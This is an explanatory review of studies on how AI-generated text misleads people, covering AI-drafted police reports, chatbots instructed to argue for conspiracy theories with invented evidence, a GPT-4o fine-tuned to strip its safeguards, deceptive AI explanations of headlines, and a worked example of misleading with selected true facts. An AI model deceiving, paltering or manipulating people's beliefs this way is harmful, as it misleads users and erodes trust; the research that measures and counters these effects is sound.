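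Doubt about a true memory can help if it prompts someone to reread the article, but participants in this experiment couldn't do that before the test. Hedrih also notes that they had a single source and no personal stake in the subject, whereas people outside the laboratory usually have several sources and can check what matters to them.

### How AI drafts a police report

Police officers are one group who have to read AI-written accounts of events they already know about. The best-known product for writing these accounts is Draft One, from Axon, which also makes body cameras. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the legal scholar Ferguson (2025) writes that Draft One uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft. The officer fills in a few missing facts, edits the text and submits it as the official account.

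Before the officer sees anything, speech-recognition software transcribes the audio and the language model writes a narrative from the transcript. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, notes that the speech-recognition software can get unclear audio wrong or insert made-up text, and that the language model can then add its own hallucinations. Draft One also leaves prompts, which the ACLU calls "insert statements", for the officer to add needed details.

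According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Generated Police Reports Must Have Guardrails*, Axon presents two other features as safeguards. An officer must review and approve every draft, and the software works only from the audio. Using only audio stops the model from misinterpreting the video, but the report will omit anything that happened in silence unless somebody mentions it or the officer adds it. With other products, officers may type in the facts or answer spoken questions, and some systems analyse video, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

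The OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) describes an AI-generated report from Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up the sound of a Disney film. An officer who reads the draft will catch an error like that. A wrong number of people or a threat attributed to the wrong speaker is more dangerous because it is plausible, and officers may blame their own memory when the draft differs from what they remember, as witnesses did in Zhou and colleagues' study.

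*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) similarly warns that officers are unlikely to correct mistakes made by tools that transcribe victims' calls and interviews, because they won't remember the whole conversation and comparing the transcript with the recording takes a long time. Mistakes are more likely when a victim is crying or has an accent that the software handles badly, and they can change the meaning of a sentence. The paper assesses this risk but doesn't measure how many mistakes officers miss. Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tried such a tool for calls, summaries and draft reports, and has stopped using it.

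Drafts can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues that a company selling both report-writing software and other police technology has an incentive to keep unflattering details about its own products out of the reports. He presents this as a possibility, not a documented practice. Experiments on the misinformation effect mostly add or change details, so they provide little evidence about how well a reviewer would notice a missing one.

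A missed error can have serious consequences. Ferguson writes that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and influences charges, detention before trial and plea bargains. He is most concerned about minor offences, where there is little further investigation to expose a mistake. Later readers may also not know that AI drafted the report. Documents uncovered by the journalist Tekendra Parmar show that departments had turned off tools that identify AI-written reports, according to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025).

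Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found that a small but growing number of departments in the state use AI for reports. The Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. Departments want to save time because many are short of staff, and Axon claims that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report, according to the Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

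### An erroneous report read a day later

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested how errors in AI-generated police reports affect readers who already know the facts. First, 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated report about it that was either accurate or contained misinformation, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

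The misinformation significantly impaired people's memory and changed how they perceived the incident. The abstract doesn't give the size of either effect, and with this many people, even a small effect could be statistically significant. If half of them read each version, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would be enough.

Even so, the result is evidence that an AI-written text can distort memory without any conversation, at least when people read it a day after learning the facts. The article experiment had left that question open. The delay may be why Spearing and colleagues found a clear effect while the effect of the misleading summary was doubtful, but their experiment also had far more participants and used different material.

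The effect on perceptions matters as much as the effect on memory. An error in the report could influence a prosecutor who uses it to decide whether to bring charges, even if the prosecutor remembers which document the error came from. This is closer to misinformation reliance than to false memory.

AI wrote both versions of the report, so comparing them shows the effect of the errors, not of AI authorship. A careless or dishonest officer's report might have the same effect. Discover's *Even With Police Body Cam Footage, Witnesses Can Be Misled* describes earlier research in which falsified police reports changed people's memory of body-camera footage. Deryn Strange, the senior author of that research, is also one of Spearing's co-authors.

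The erroneous report had more influence on people who strongly identified with the police. They may have trusted it more because it was a police document, or the false details may have fit what they already believed about such incidents. Loftus and colleagues note that false memories form more easily when they fit a person's existing beliefs. The greater influence on these people is worrying for a system that relies on police officers to catch the errors, since most officers presumably identify with the police. But it is a correlation, and people who identify with the police may differ from others in many ways.

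The participants also differed from an officer reviewing a draft in that they knew about the incident only from a written summary, which is easy to confuse with a second written account. An officer who was there can draw on sights and sounds, and may review the draft less than a day later. But being there doesn't guarantee a reliable memory. Loftus and colleagues describe a study in which military personnel who went through a highly stressful 30-minute interrogation during a training exercise were still vulnerable to false information about it afterwards. The participants who read the summary were perhaps closest to a supervisor who hears what happened one day and reads the report the next.

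### Looking for errors and watching the footage

Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards: active error monitoring (reviewing the report to find mistakes) and watching the body-camera footage.

The journal article describes the safeguards as "largely effective" at reducing the effects of misinformation. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference poster, says in its abstract that they gave "partial protection". The two descriptions are compatible. For example, if an erroneous report raised the rate of memory errors by 20 percentage points and a safeguard reduced that increase to 6, it would have removed most of the effect but not all of it. The safeguards may also have worked better for memory than for perceptions, or one safeguard may have worked better than the other. The published summaries don't settle which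 of these happened, but neither phrase means that the safeguards removed the effect completely.

A small remaining effect would also be hard to detect. If the researchers divided the participants evenly between the two reports and three conditions (no safeguard, error monitoring and footage), each group would have 72 people. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. A safeguard could therefore leave a smaller effect and still appear to have worked completely.

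Error monitoring also helped in the knowledge-neglect research, where checking each sentence protected readers better than a general warning did. Loftus and colleagues report a similar pattern for eyewitness memory. In a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay, warnings given after the misinformation reduced its effect by nearly half on average, but the results ranged from no benefit to complete protection. Warnings about specific details worked much better than general ones. Monitoring makes readers examine specific details. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a general disclaimer about AI-generated information, which does not make readers do this.

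Error monitoring works only if reviewers remember enough to notice an error. If there is footage, they can compare the report with that instead. But the earlier experiments with falsified reports suggest that people can misremember footage too, so checking the draft with the recording open is probably safer than watching the recording first and relying on memory.

Both safeguards use up some of the time that the software is supposed to save. If a report takes 40 minutes to write by hand and 20 with an AI draft, an officer who then watches half an hour of footage spends 50 minutes on it. An officer under pressure may just read the draft once and approve it. This would satisfy a rule that officers must review every draft, but it would be closer to what participants did without a safeguard than to active error monitoring.

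## Belief in false claims after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot

Readers of a faulty summary or police report may already know the facts, but people also ask chatbots about things they have never been able to check, such as whether a government covered up an assassination. Studies of these conversations measure changes in belief rather than false memories.

Some of this research began as an attempt to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, tried to refute that evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used the same design with GPT-5.2, a later model, and belief fell by an average of 14.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale. A chatbot that can persuade people to give up false beliefs might also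 be able to persuade them of false claims.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Researchers tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for believing and doubting it. Popular choices included the Kennedy assassination, the Moon landings and the origin of COVID-19. A language model screened out people who seemed to have made up their minds, and each description was turned into a one-sentence statement. Participants rated their statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued.

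The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. They typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes, then rated the statement again.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o given extra training to remove its safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The third used the standard model with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

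| Model | Participants | Belief change when it argued for the theory | Belief change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. An average rise of 12 or 13 points would move someone from complete uncertainty to leaning towards the theory, but well short of conviction. Shifts of 40 points or more were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory.

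Not every theory was clearly false. The idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory is still in dispute, for example, so a rise in belief does not always mean that people came to believe something false.

The experiments also had no group that talked with a chatbot about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues included one, and belief fell by only 1.4 points after conversations about subjects such as firefighters or cats and dogs. This suggests that rating a theory twice does little to change belief in it, although most of their participants believed the theory at the start.

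The lack of a control group hardly weakens the evidence that chatbots can change belief. Any drift would affect both groups equally, so the gap between them (25.7 points in the first experiment) must come from which side the chatbot took. The lack matters more when comparing how much the chatbot raised belief with how much it lowered it. If belief would have risen by two points anyway, the chatbot in the first experiment raised it by 11.6 points in one group and lowered it by 14.1 in the other. The results therefore show that a chatbot can substantially mislead undecided people, but they are weaker evidence that it misleads them as easily as it corrects them.

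### Newer models

The fourth experiment used four newer models with their developers' normal safeguards: Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory, and people assigned to be misled by it came to believe the theory less. GPT-5.2 was the exception, and the experiments as a whole gave no consistent sign that truth was more persuasive than falsehood.

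OpenAI's GPT-4o had followed similar instructions, so GPT-5.2's refusals show that a developer can make this kind of misuse harder. The refusals don't protect people from someone who uses a more compliant model or removes the safeguards, as the researchers did in their first experiment.

People liked the chatbot better when it argued for the conspiracy theory. They rated its arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative and reported learning more from it. Their trust in AI also rose more. Their impressions of the chatbot therefore did not help them recognize that it was misleading them. It may have made a better impression because most people have already heard the official account of a famous event, so more of the case against it is new to them.

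Before and after the conversation in the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a post about the theory for an imaginary social media account and rated how likely they would be to share it. Language models rated how strongly the posts supported the theory, without information about which chatbot each person had talked with. The chatbot changed the posts a great deal when it argued against the theory but had little effect when it argued for it.

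People may be reluctant to promote a conspiracy theory in public even when they privately find it more plausible. But this reluctance may be smaller than it looks, because the main analysis gave all four models equal weight, including GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the conspiracy theories. That would reduce the average effect of the chatbots that were supposed to mislead. The posts were also imaginary, so nobody had to face the reactions of friends or colleagues.

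### Misleading people with true statements

The researchers had another AI system, Perplexity's Sonar, search the web and score the chatbots' factual claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Claims by the model without safeguards averaged 70 when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 79 when it argued against one. About 20% of its claims for the theories scored below 40, compared with 10% of its claims against them. Claims by the standard GPT-4o averaged 77 when it argued for a theory and 89 when it argued against one. With the instruction to be accurate, the averages were 90 and 91.

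Most of what the chatbots told people was accurate, even when they were allowed to lie. In the first three experiments, belief in a theory still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that argued for it.

Those conversations may have been about theories with more suspicious facts behind them, which would make it easier to be both accurate and persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tests this more directly. A prompt that increased the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points did not make the AI significantly more persuasive, but that increase is too small to settle whether falsehoods help. In the study's most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%, though the falsehoods may have been a by-product of packing in more claims.

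Accurate claims can raise false belief if someone chooses them to support one side and leaves out the context. Psychologists call this paltering. Suppose a woman is unsure whether her water company is hiding a leak that causes cancer. A chatbot with instructions to argue for the leak, using only true statements, tells her four things:

- Twelve people on her estate have had a cancer diagnosis in the past five years.
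- The company replaced the estate's pipes last spring, working at night.
- It published its water tests with several passages blacked out.
- Its safety director left the same month.

The chatbot doesn't mention that 400 people live on the estate. At a typical rate of six diagnoses a year per 1,000 people, one would expect twelve in five years. The company is replacing pipes all over town, and works at night so that people have water during the day. The blacked-out passages contain customers' addresses. The director was 66 and retired.

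A fact is evidence for a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when the theory is false. Without the context, the woman might reasonably think that each of the four facts is twice as likely if there is a leak. If she starts with even odds and treats the facts as independent, the odds of a leak become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. With the context, each fact is about equally likely whether or not there is a leak, so she should stay at 50%.

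She could also protect herself by thinking about how the chatbot chose its facts. Anyone who searches for suspicious facts about a large company will probably find four, whether or not the company is hiding a leak. But she can do this only if she realises the chatbot is presenting one side.

In one version of their experiment, Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief in conspiracy theories fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI was arguing against these theories, so changing their minds was often the right response. The result still suggests that knowing a chatbot's aim does little to make people discount its arguments.

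The same study also shows how much the evidence matters. When the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Asking it for shorter replies, or presenting the conversation as a debate, did not noticeably weaken the effect. In a second experiment with GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. People seem to respond mainly to the arguments, so a chatbot can correct their beliefs but can also mislead them with a one-sided selection of arguments.

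Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the reduction came from about 15% of the conversations, in which the model did not really argue for the theory as instructed and belief fell by 14.4 points. Some of these began with arguments for the theory and turned against it as the model laid out the facts. Excluding all of the 15%, the average rise was about 7.8 points, or two thirds of the rise with the standard instructions. The rest of the reduction presumably came from weaker arguments.

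The comparison is between separate experiments, and participants in the third were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. But belief fell by similar amounts in both when the chatbot argued against the theory, so the younger group was probably not harder to persuade in general.

An AI fact-checker will make some mistakes, although according to the researchers Sonar's verdicts tend to agree with those of professionals. Paltering is a problem even for a perfect fact-checker, which would pass all four statements about the water company. Anyone who evaluates AI text one claim at a time has the same problem.

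### False explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether a false verdict is more convincing when an AI explains it. They give the example of a chatbot that blames vaccine production for climate change and names two manufacturing processes. Vaccine makers use both, but there is no evidence that either causes significant emissions.

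The researchers generated the explanations by giving GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a headline and having it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". After they filtered the explanations for relevance and checked them, 28 headlines remained, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 true and false headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, sometimes deceptively, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation. The table shows the average ratings after this feedback, calculated from the published regression.

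| Headline | AI's verdict | Verdict only | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "False" (honest) | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | "True" (deceptive) | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | "True" (honest) | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | "False" (deceptive) | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Without an explanation, a deceptive verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01, compared with an honest verdict. With explanations, the differences grew to 1.03 and 1.41, so the verdict alone accounted for most of the effect. People who saw deceptive explanations believed false headlines more than true ones, although both average ratings were on the "false" side of the scale.

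Danry and colleagues give larger figures for true headlines. They report that a deceptive verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. These coefficients measure how much the effects differ between true and false headlines, so they overstate how much belief in true headlines fell.

Explanations did not always make deceptive verdicts more persuasive. In a parallel test with 610 people and trivia statements, deceptive verdicts changed people's beliefs even more than they did for headlines, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. People may have had less reason to resist a verdict about trivia.

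People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, which is the result the paper's title refers to. The extra change was 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This may be due more to where people started on the scale than to how convincing the explanations were. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but down by 3 after a deceptive one. If most people start out closer to the correct answer, deceptive explanations have more room to move them. A fairer test would compare people who began at the middle of the scale.

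The researchers also examined whether the explanation's logic mattered. They called an explanation logically valid if the verdict would have to be right whenever the explanation was true. Suppose a false headline says that a city has banned bicycles. "The council voted to prohibit all bicycles" would support the headline if it were true. "Cyclists caused several accidents last year" would not, because a city can have accidents without banning bicycles.

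Invalid logic reduced the effect of deception on belief in false headlines by 0.35 points (p = 0.02). The average rating was about 2.35 after an invalid deceptive explanation and 2.39 after a deceptive verdict with no explanation, so a bad argument seems to have added nothing. Danry and colleagues make the stronger claim that they found no effect of invalid explanations on belief in false headlines. But 2.35 is well above the ratings after honest feedback, presumably because the verdict itself was persuasive. For true headlines, invalid logic made no significant difference.

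Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the logically valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, some of which may have been easier to believe. To isolate the effect of logic, researchers would need to write both kinds of explanation for the same headline. Until someone does, the paper's suggestion that lessons in logic could protect people is plausible but untested.

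People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to deceive. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's subject were, if anything, more easily swayed by a deceptive explanation. This second result comes from an exploratory analysis, and people's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor measure of what they know.

### People who are confident in their answer

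The conspiracy experiments excluded everyone who firmly believed or rejected the theory. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this made the remaining participants easier to mislead. In that study, psychology students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

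In the first two experiments, the last of the five questions was one the student had been very unsure about. GPT-4.5 was no better at persuading people of true answers than of false ones. In the first experiment, it succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The first question was different because the students had been very confident in their answers. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. Students who are confident and correct probably often know why their answer is correct and can compare that reason with the chatbot's argument, while students who are unsure have less to compare it with.

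Even confident students could still be persuaded, however. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against the correct answer that each student had been surest of. Among students who got no feedback on earlier questions, it succeeded 38% of the time if it had been right about all of those questions and 48% if it had been wrong about all of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who learned the right answer after each conversation did take its record into account, and it succeeded with them 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong.

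Jones and colleagues also found that conversation was more persuasive than simply stating the answer (42% compared with 17%). They found false statements in 51% of the conversations with a language model and misleading ones in 37%. The students were answering puzzles in which intuition is often wrong, so the percentages may not apply to conspiracy theories. But the results suggest that chatbots may be less likely to persuade people of a false theory if they have good reasons to reject it than if they are undecided, like the people in the conspiracy experiments.

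### Changing an answer without changing a belief

Participants may have moved the slider because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Someone who rates a theory at 50, listens to arguments for it and then sees the same slider may feel that leaving it at 50 would be rude or stubborn.

Some participants may have reported less belief in their conspiracy theory just to go along with the chatbot. The paper on the conspiracy experiments cites Mummolo and Peterson, who found that telling people the purpose of a survey experiment did little to change their answers. In the experiment without facts, GPT-4 still told people that their theory was false, so its aim was just as obvious, but belief fell only about a third as much as in the normal version. If people had mainly been going along with the chatbot, they should have done so in both versions. The comparison does not rule out compliance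 completely, because some people may have felt obliged to concede only when they heard a good argument.

Compliance is a bigger worry in the headline experiment, where the AI gave a verdict and participants were asked right afterwards whether they would like to revise their answer. Some may have taken the verdict as the right answer to a quiz and copied it without being convinced. A later test without the AI's verdict in view would have helped show whether they believed it.

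### Correction after a misleading conversation

Because the conspiracy experiments involved deliberately misleading people, the researchers corrected the false claims before participants left. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards, participants typically believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start of the study.

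Belief probably fell below its starting point because the second chatbot also gave people new reasons to doubt the theory. This is encouraging, but few people get such thorough help outside an experiment. The correction came within minutes, addressed the exact arguments participants had heard, and followed an admission that the first chatbot might have deceived them. Someone who reads a general fact-check a month later has none of these advantages and may not connect it with the earlier conversation.

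Rebutting false claims also doesn't help when a chatbot has misled someone with selected true ones. Correcting the woman worried about her water would require finding out what the first chatbot left out, then telling her the number of residents and the reason for the night work.

Because researchers corrected participants immediately, these experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Researchers can more easily wait to measure beliefs again when the chatbot is meant to correct people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) followed up with participants about a month after the conversation. The robbery experiment tracked misled people for a week, but it measured false memories of a film, which may last longer or shorter than a belief about a conspiracy.

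It is also unclear how long the correction's effect lasts. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews research on ordinary fact-checks, whose results are mixed. Fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still had a measurable benefit two weeks later, while the benefit of fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks. If people forget a correction sooner than the argument it rebutted, the false belief could return. The last measurement in the conspiracy experiments came immediately after the correction, too early to detect this.

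## Whether AI-written falsehoods are believed more than human-written ones

The chatbots in the conspiracy experiments could mislead people, but nobody measured how well a person would have done with the same instructions. To find out whether AI text is more convincing than human text, researchers have to show readers both without telling them who wrote each text. These experiments measure whether readers judge a text to be true or false, not what they later believe or remember.

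### Tweets by GPT-3 and by Twitter users

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) made an early and often-cited comparison in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They gave 697 people an online quiz with one tweet on each of 11 subjects, such as vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth. The tweets came from a pool of 220, half written by GPT-3 and half by Twitter users, and half of each set were false. Participants judged whether each tweet was accurate and whether a person or a computer had written it.

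Readers scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3. The table shows these scores, and those for true tweets, as the share of tweets that readers accepted as accurate.

| Tweets | By Twitter users | By GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| False | 8% | 11% |
| True | 72% | 84% |

Readers believed about three more false tweets per hundred when GPT-3 wrote them than when people did. The difference was larger for true tweets, where readers believed twelve more per hundred from GPT-3. At these rates, someone who judged 100 true and 100 false tweets from each source would make 27 mistakes about GPT-3's tweets and 36 about the human ones, so readers judged GPT-3's tweets more accurately overall.

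Participants attributed about 60% of the false tweets to a human author, whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. Mistaking GPT-3 for a person therefore does not explain why they believed its tweets.

The three-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which participants were chosen (p = 0.0032), but it could depend on which tweets were chosen, since there were only 55 false tweets of each kind. The gap would have been the same if five of GPT-3's tweets had each fooled an extra third of their readers and the other 50 had done no better than the human tweets. However, Spitale and colleagues got comparable results when they averaged the scores by subject. The participants also knew they were looking for disinformation, so 8% and 11% probably understate how often people accept such tweets while scrolling.

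### The same war stories in 27 countries

Stefkovics and Gere (2026) ran a much larger, preregistered experiment, reported in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*. They surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025 and analysed the answers of 26,437.

All the items were about the war in Ukraine. The researchers collected real and fake headlines with photographs, then gave each headline to GPT-4o, which wrote a similar one, added explanatory text and made a picture. Each participant saw eight items (two real headlines, two fake ones, two AI versions of real headlines and two AI versions of fake ones), but never both versions of the same story. They rated each item from 1 (does not seem real at all) to 4 (seems completely real). Two of the averages below are calculated from the others, which Stefkovics and Gere published.

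| News item | Human version | GPT-4o version |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 2.12 | 2.18 |
| Real | 2.56 | 2.63 |

People found the fake stories about 0.07 standard deviations more believable in GPT-4o's version. If one randomly chosen person read the human version and another read GPT-4o's, the second would find the story more believable about 52 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Whether a story was true mattered about seven times as much as who had written it. People were about equally willing to share both versions (31% for GPT-4o's and 29% for the human ones, real and fake items combined). Authorship made little difference in any country or demographic group.

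Stefkovics and Gere predicted that people would find the AI versions less credible. They write that they found weak evidence for this, but people in their study found the AI versions slightly more credible.

The study had enough readers to detect tiny differences between groups of them, but it used few stories. The paper gives the total as 24 in one place, but its description of how the researchers made the items implies 32, so there were six or eight of each kind. One unusually convincing picture could account for a difference of 0.06 points. The result is still good evidence against a large advantage for AI text of this kind, because such an advantage would have shown up in the more than 200,000 ratings.

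### Claims about COVID-19 and other false stories

In one experiment, participants rated false claims written by GPT-4 as less accurate than false claims written by humans, but were equally willing to share both. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) showed 988 Americans 20 false claims about COVID-19, ten from each source. Participants weren't told that the claims were false or that an AI had written any of them. Their accuracy ratings were only weakly related to their willingness to share (a correlation of 0.162), so a less believable claim can still spread.

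Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, asked 1,601 people in Spain and the UK to rate short news articles about three false stories: that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that the British government had changed its citizen registry to match a new dictionary definition of "woman", and that COVID-19 vaccines had created a new blood type. ChatGPT and human writers each wrote articles that supported the story, opposed it or took a neutral tone.

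Song and colleagues conclude that authorship had no significant effect overall. Their main statistical model doesn't really establish this, because its coefficient for AI authorship (0.04 points) applies only to neutral articles about electric cars. Adding the other published coefficients gives the difference for each type of article. Among articles that supported the false story, ChatGPT's scored higher by 0.40 points for electric cars, 0.37 for the dictionary and 0.18 for vaccines, on a scale of seven or eight points (the paper gives both). The average difference is about 0.3 points, but the researchers did not test it, and it rests on nine articles by each kind of author in each country.

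In their second model, which accounts for clickbait headlines and insulting language, ChatGPT's articles also scored 0.35 points higher than human-written ones among articles without insults. But that figure includes articles that opposed the false stories. The largest single difference, 1.33 points, was for articles denying that vaccines had created a new blood type, where greater trust meant believing something true.

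### Studies of LLM-generated news

Two papers from 2026 used the same online platform, where people rate news texts on sliders for how human and how genuine they seem. For the first, *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people. Participants couldn't reliably tell machine-written text from human-written text, and their ratings of how genuine the two kinds of text seemed overlapped almost completely.

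This is weak evidence that authorship makes no difference to belief. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, because the researchers mainly wanted to compare language models with each other, and the few human texts may not have been typical. The published numbers also contain an error. If each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five texts, as reported, they made at least 5,270 judgments, which is more than the published total.

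The second paper, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), covers 2,438 judgments by 504 people. They recognized 75.1% of the AI-written fakes as fake, but only 65.8% of the true AI-written texts as genuine. Both figures are for AI-written texts, so they don't show whether AI fakes were easier to spot than human ones.

Human-written fakes may have been harder to detect than AI-written ones in the study by Loth and colleagues. They report that people detected 68.1% of fake content overall. If that rate covers every fake in the study, people must have caught fewer than 68.1% of the human-written ones. The paper gives no separate rate for human-written fakes, so this is uncertain. Accuracy fell from 71.2% over the first ten texts to 60.9% over the 21st to 30th, perhaps because people got tired, although those who stayed that long may have differed from those who left.

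### Why the results differ

A language model could write more believable falsehoods than a person by inventing more plausible claims or by presenting the same claims more convincingly. When the AI and human texts in an experiment make different claims, researchers can't tell which of these explains a difference in belief.

| Experiment | Same false claims from both authors? | Model | AI falsehoods compared with human ones |
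|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | No, only the same subjects | GPT-3 | Three more accepted per hundred |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | No, only the same subject | GPT-4 | Rated less accurate |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | ChatGPT | About 0.3 points more trusted |
| Stefkovics and Gere | Yes | GPT-4o | 0.07 standard deviations more believable |

The result for GPT-4 may have more to do with which claims were tested than with how they were written. Bashardoust and colleagues used the prompt "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks", and so did not ask for a convincing statement. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote that the coronavirus spreads only in cold weather or places with low humidity. The human claims came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and from an earlier study. Fact-checkers tend to examine claims that have already spread, so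 the experiment probably compared GPT-4's first attempts with some of the more successful human falsehoods. A propagandist who asked GPT-4 for a hundred claims and kept the ten most convincing might have got a different result.

Selection may have favoured the AI in the tweet experiment. Spitale and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 102 false tweets, but only 80 of its replies were disinformation. The researchers left out the others and removed unfinished sentences from replies that had hit the length limit. They also kept only those tweets, whether from GPT-3 or humans, that two of them had independently classified the same way. The results therefore apply to lightly edited GPT-3 output, which is probably what someone running a disinformation campaign would post, rather than to GPT-3's average reply.

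In the European experiment, GPT-4o's versions had more text than the human headlines and a synthetic image instead of a real photograph. The extra detail may have made a story more believable while an artificial-looking picture made it less so, and a small overall difference could be the result of two larger, opposing effects. Bashardoust and colleagues used claims of similar length, and the GPT-3 tweets were about as long as the human ones, so length is unlikely to explain the results of those two studies.

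How much good writing can help a falsehood also depends on the subject. In the tweet quiz, people rejected 92% of the human falsehoods, many of them about familiar myths such as the flat Earth, and better prose can't do much for a claim that readers already know is false. News from a war is harder to check from memory. Style may vary by subject too. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* describes a study of COVID-19 misinformation in which GPT-3's versions used more emotional and eye-catching language than the human originals, which could attract some readers and put others on their guard.

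Newer models write better, but this may not matter much for short texts once a model can write them coherently. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) describe a study by Kreps and colleagues that compared three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The best articles from the smallest version scored 6.65 for credibility, and those from the largest scored 6.93. In their own experiments, with 2,340 people and 13 models, Williams and colleagues found that election disinformation from nearly all models released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time. Text from two models seemed more human than text from the human writers. But passing as human is not the same as being believed, as the tweet experiment shows.

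The newest model in the four comparisons is GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. A stronger model that researches its readers and tests several drafts might have a larger advantage than one that answers a single prompt. Even without an advantage, a language model can produce false text far more cheaply than a person can. Someone who publishes ten times as many equally believable falsehoods will probably mislead more people, and readers who see several versions of the same claim may find it more believable because it is repeated.

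### The 2026 meta-analysis

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based research consortium, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), more recent studies find that people perceive AI-generated text as more accurate and credible, while people have become more sceptical of false images and videos.

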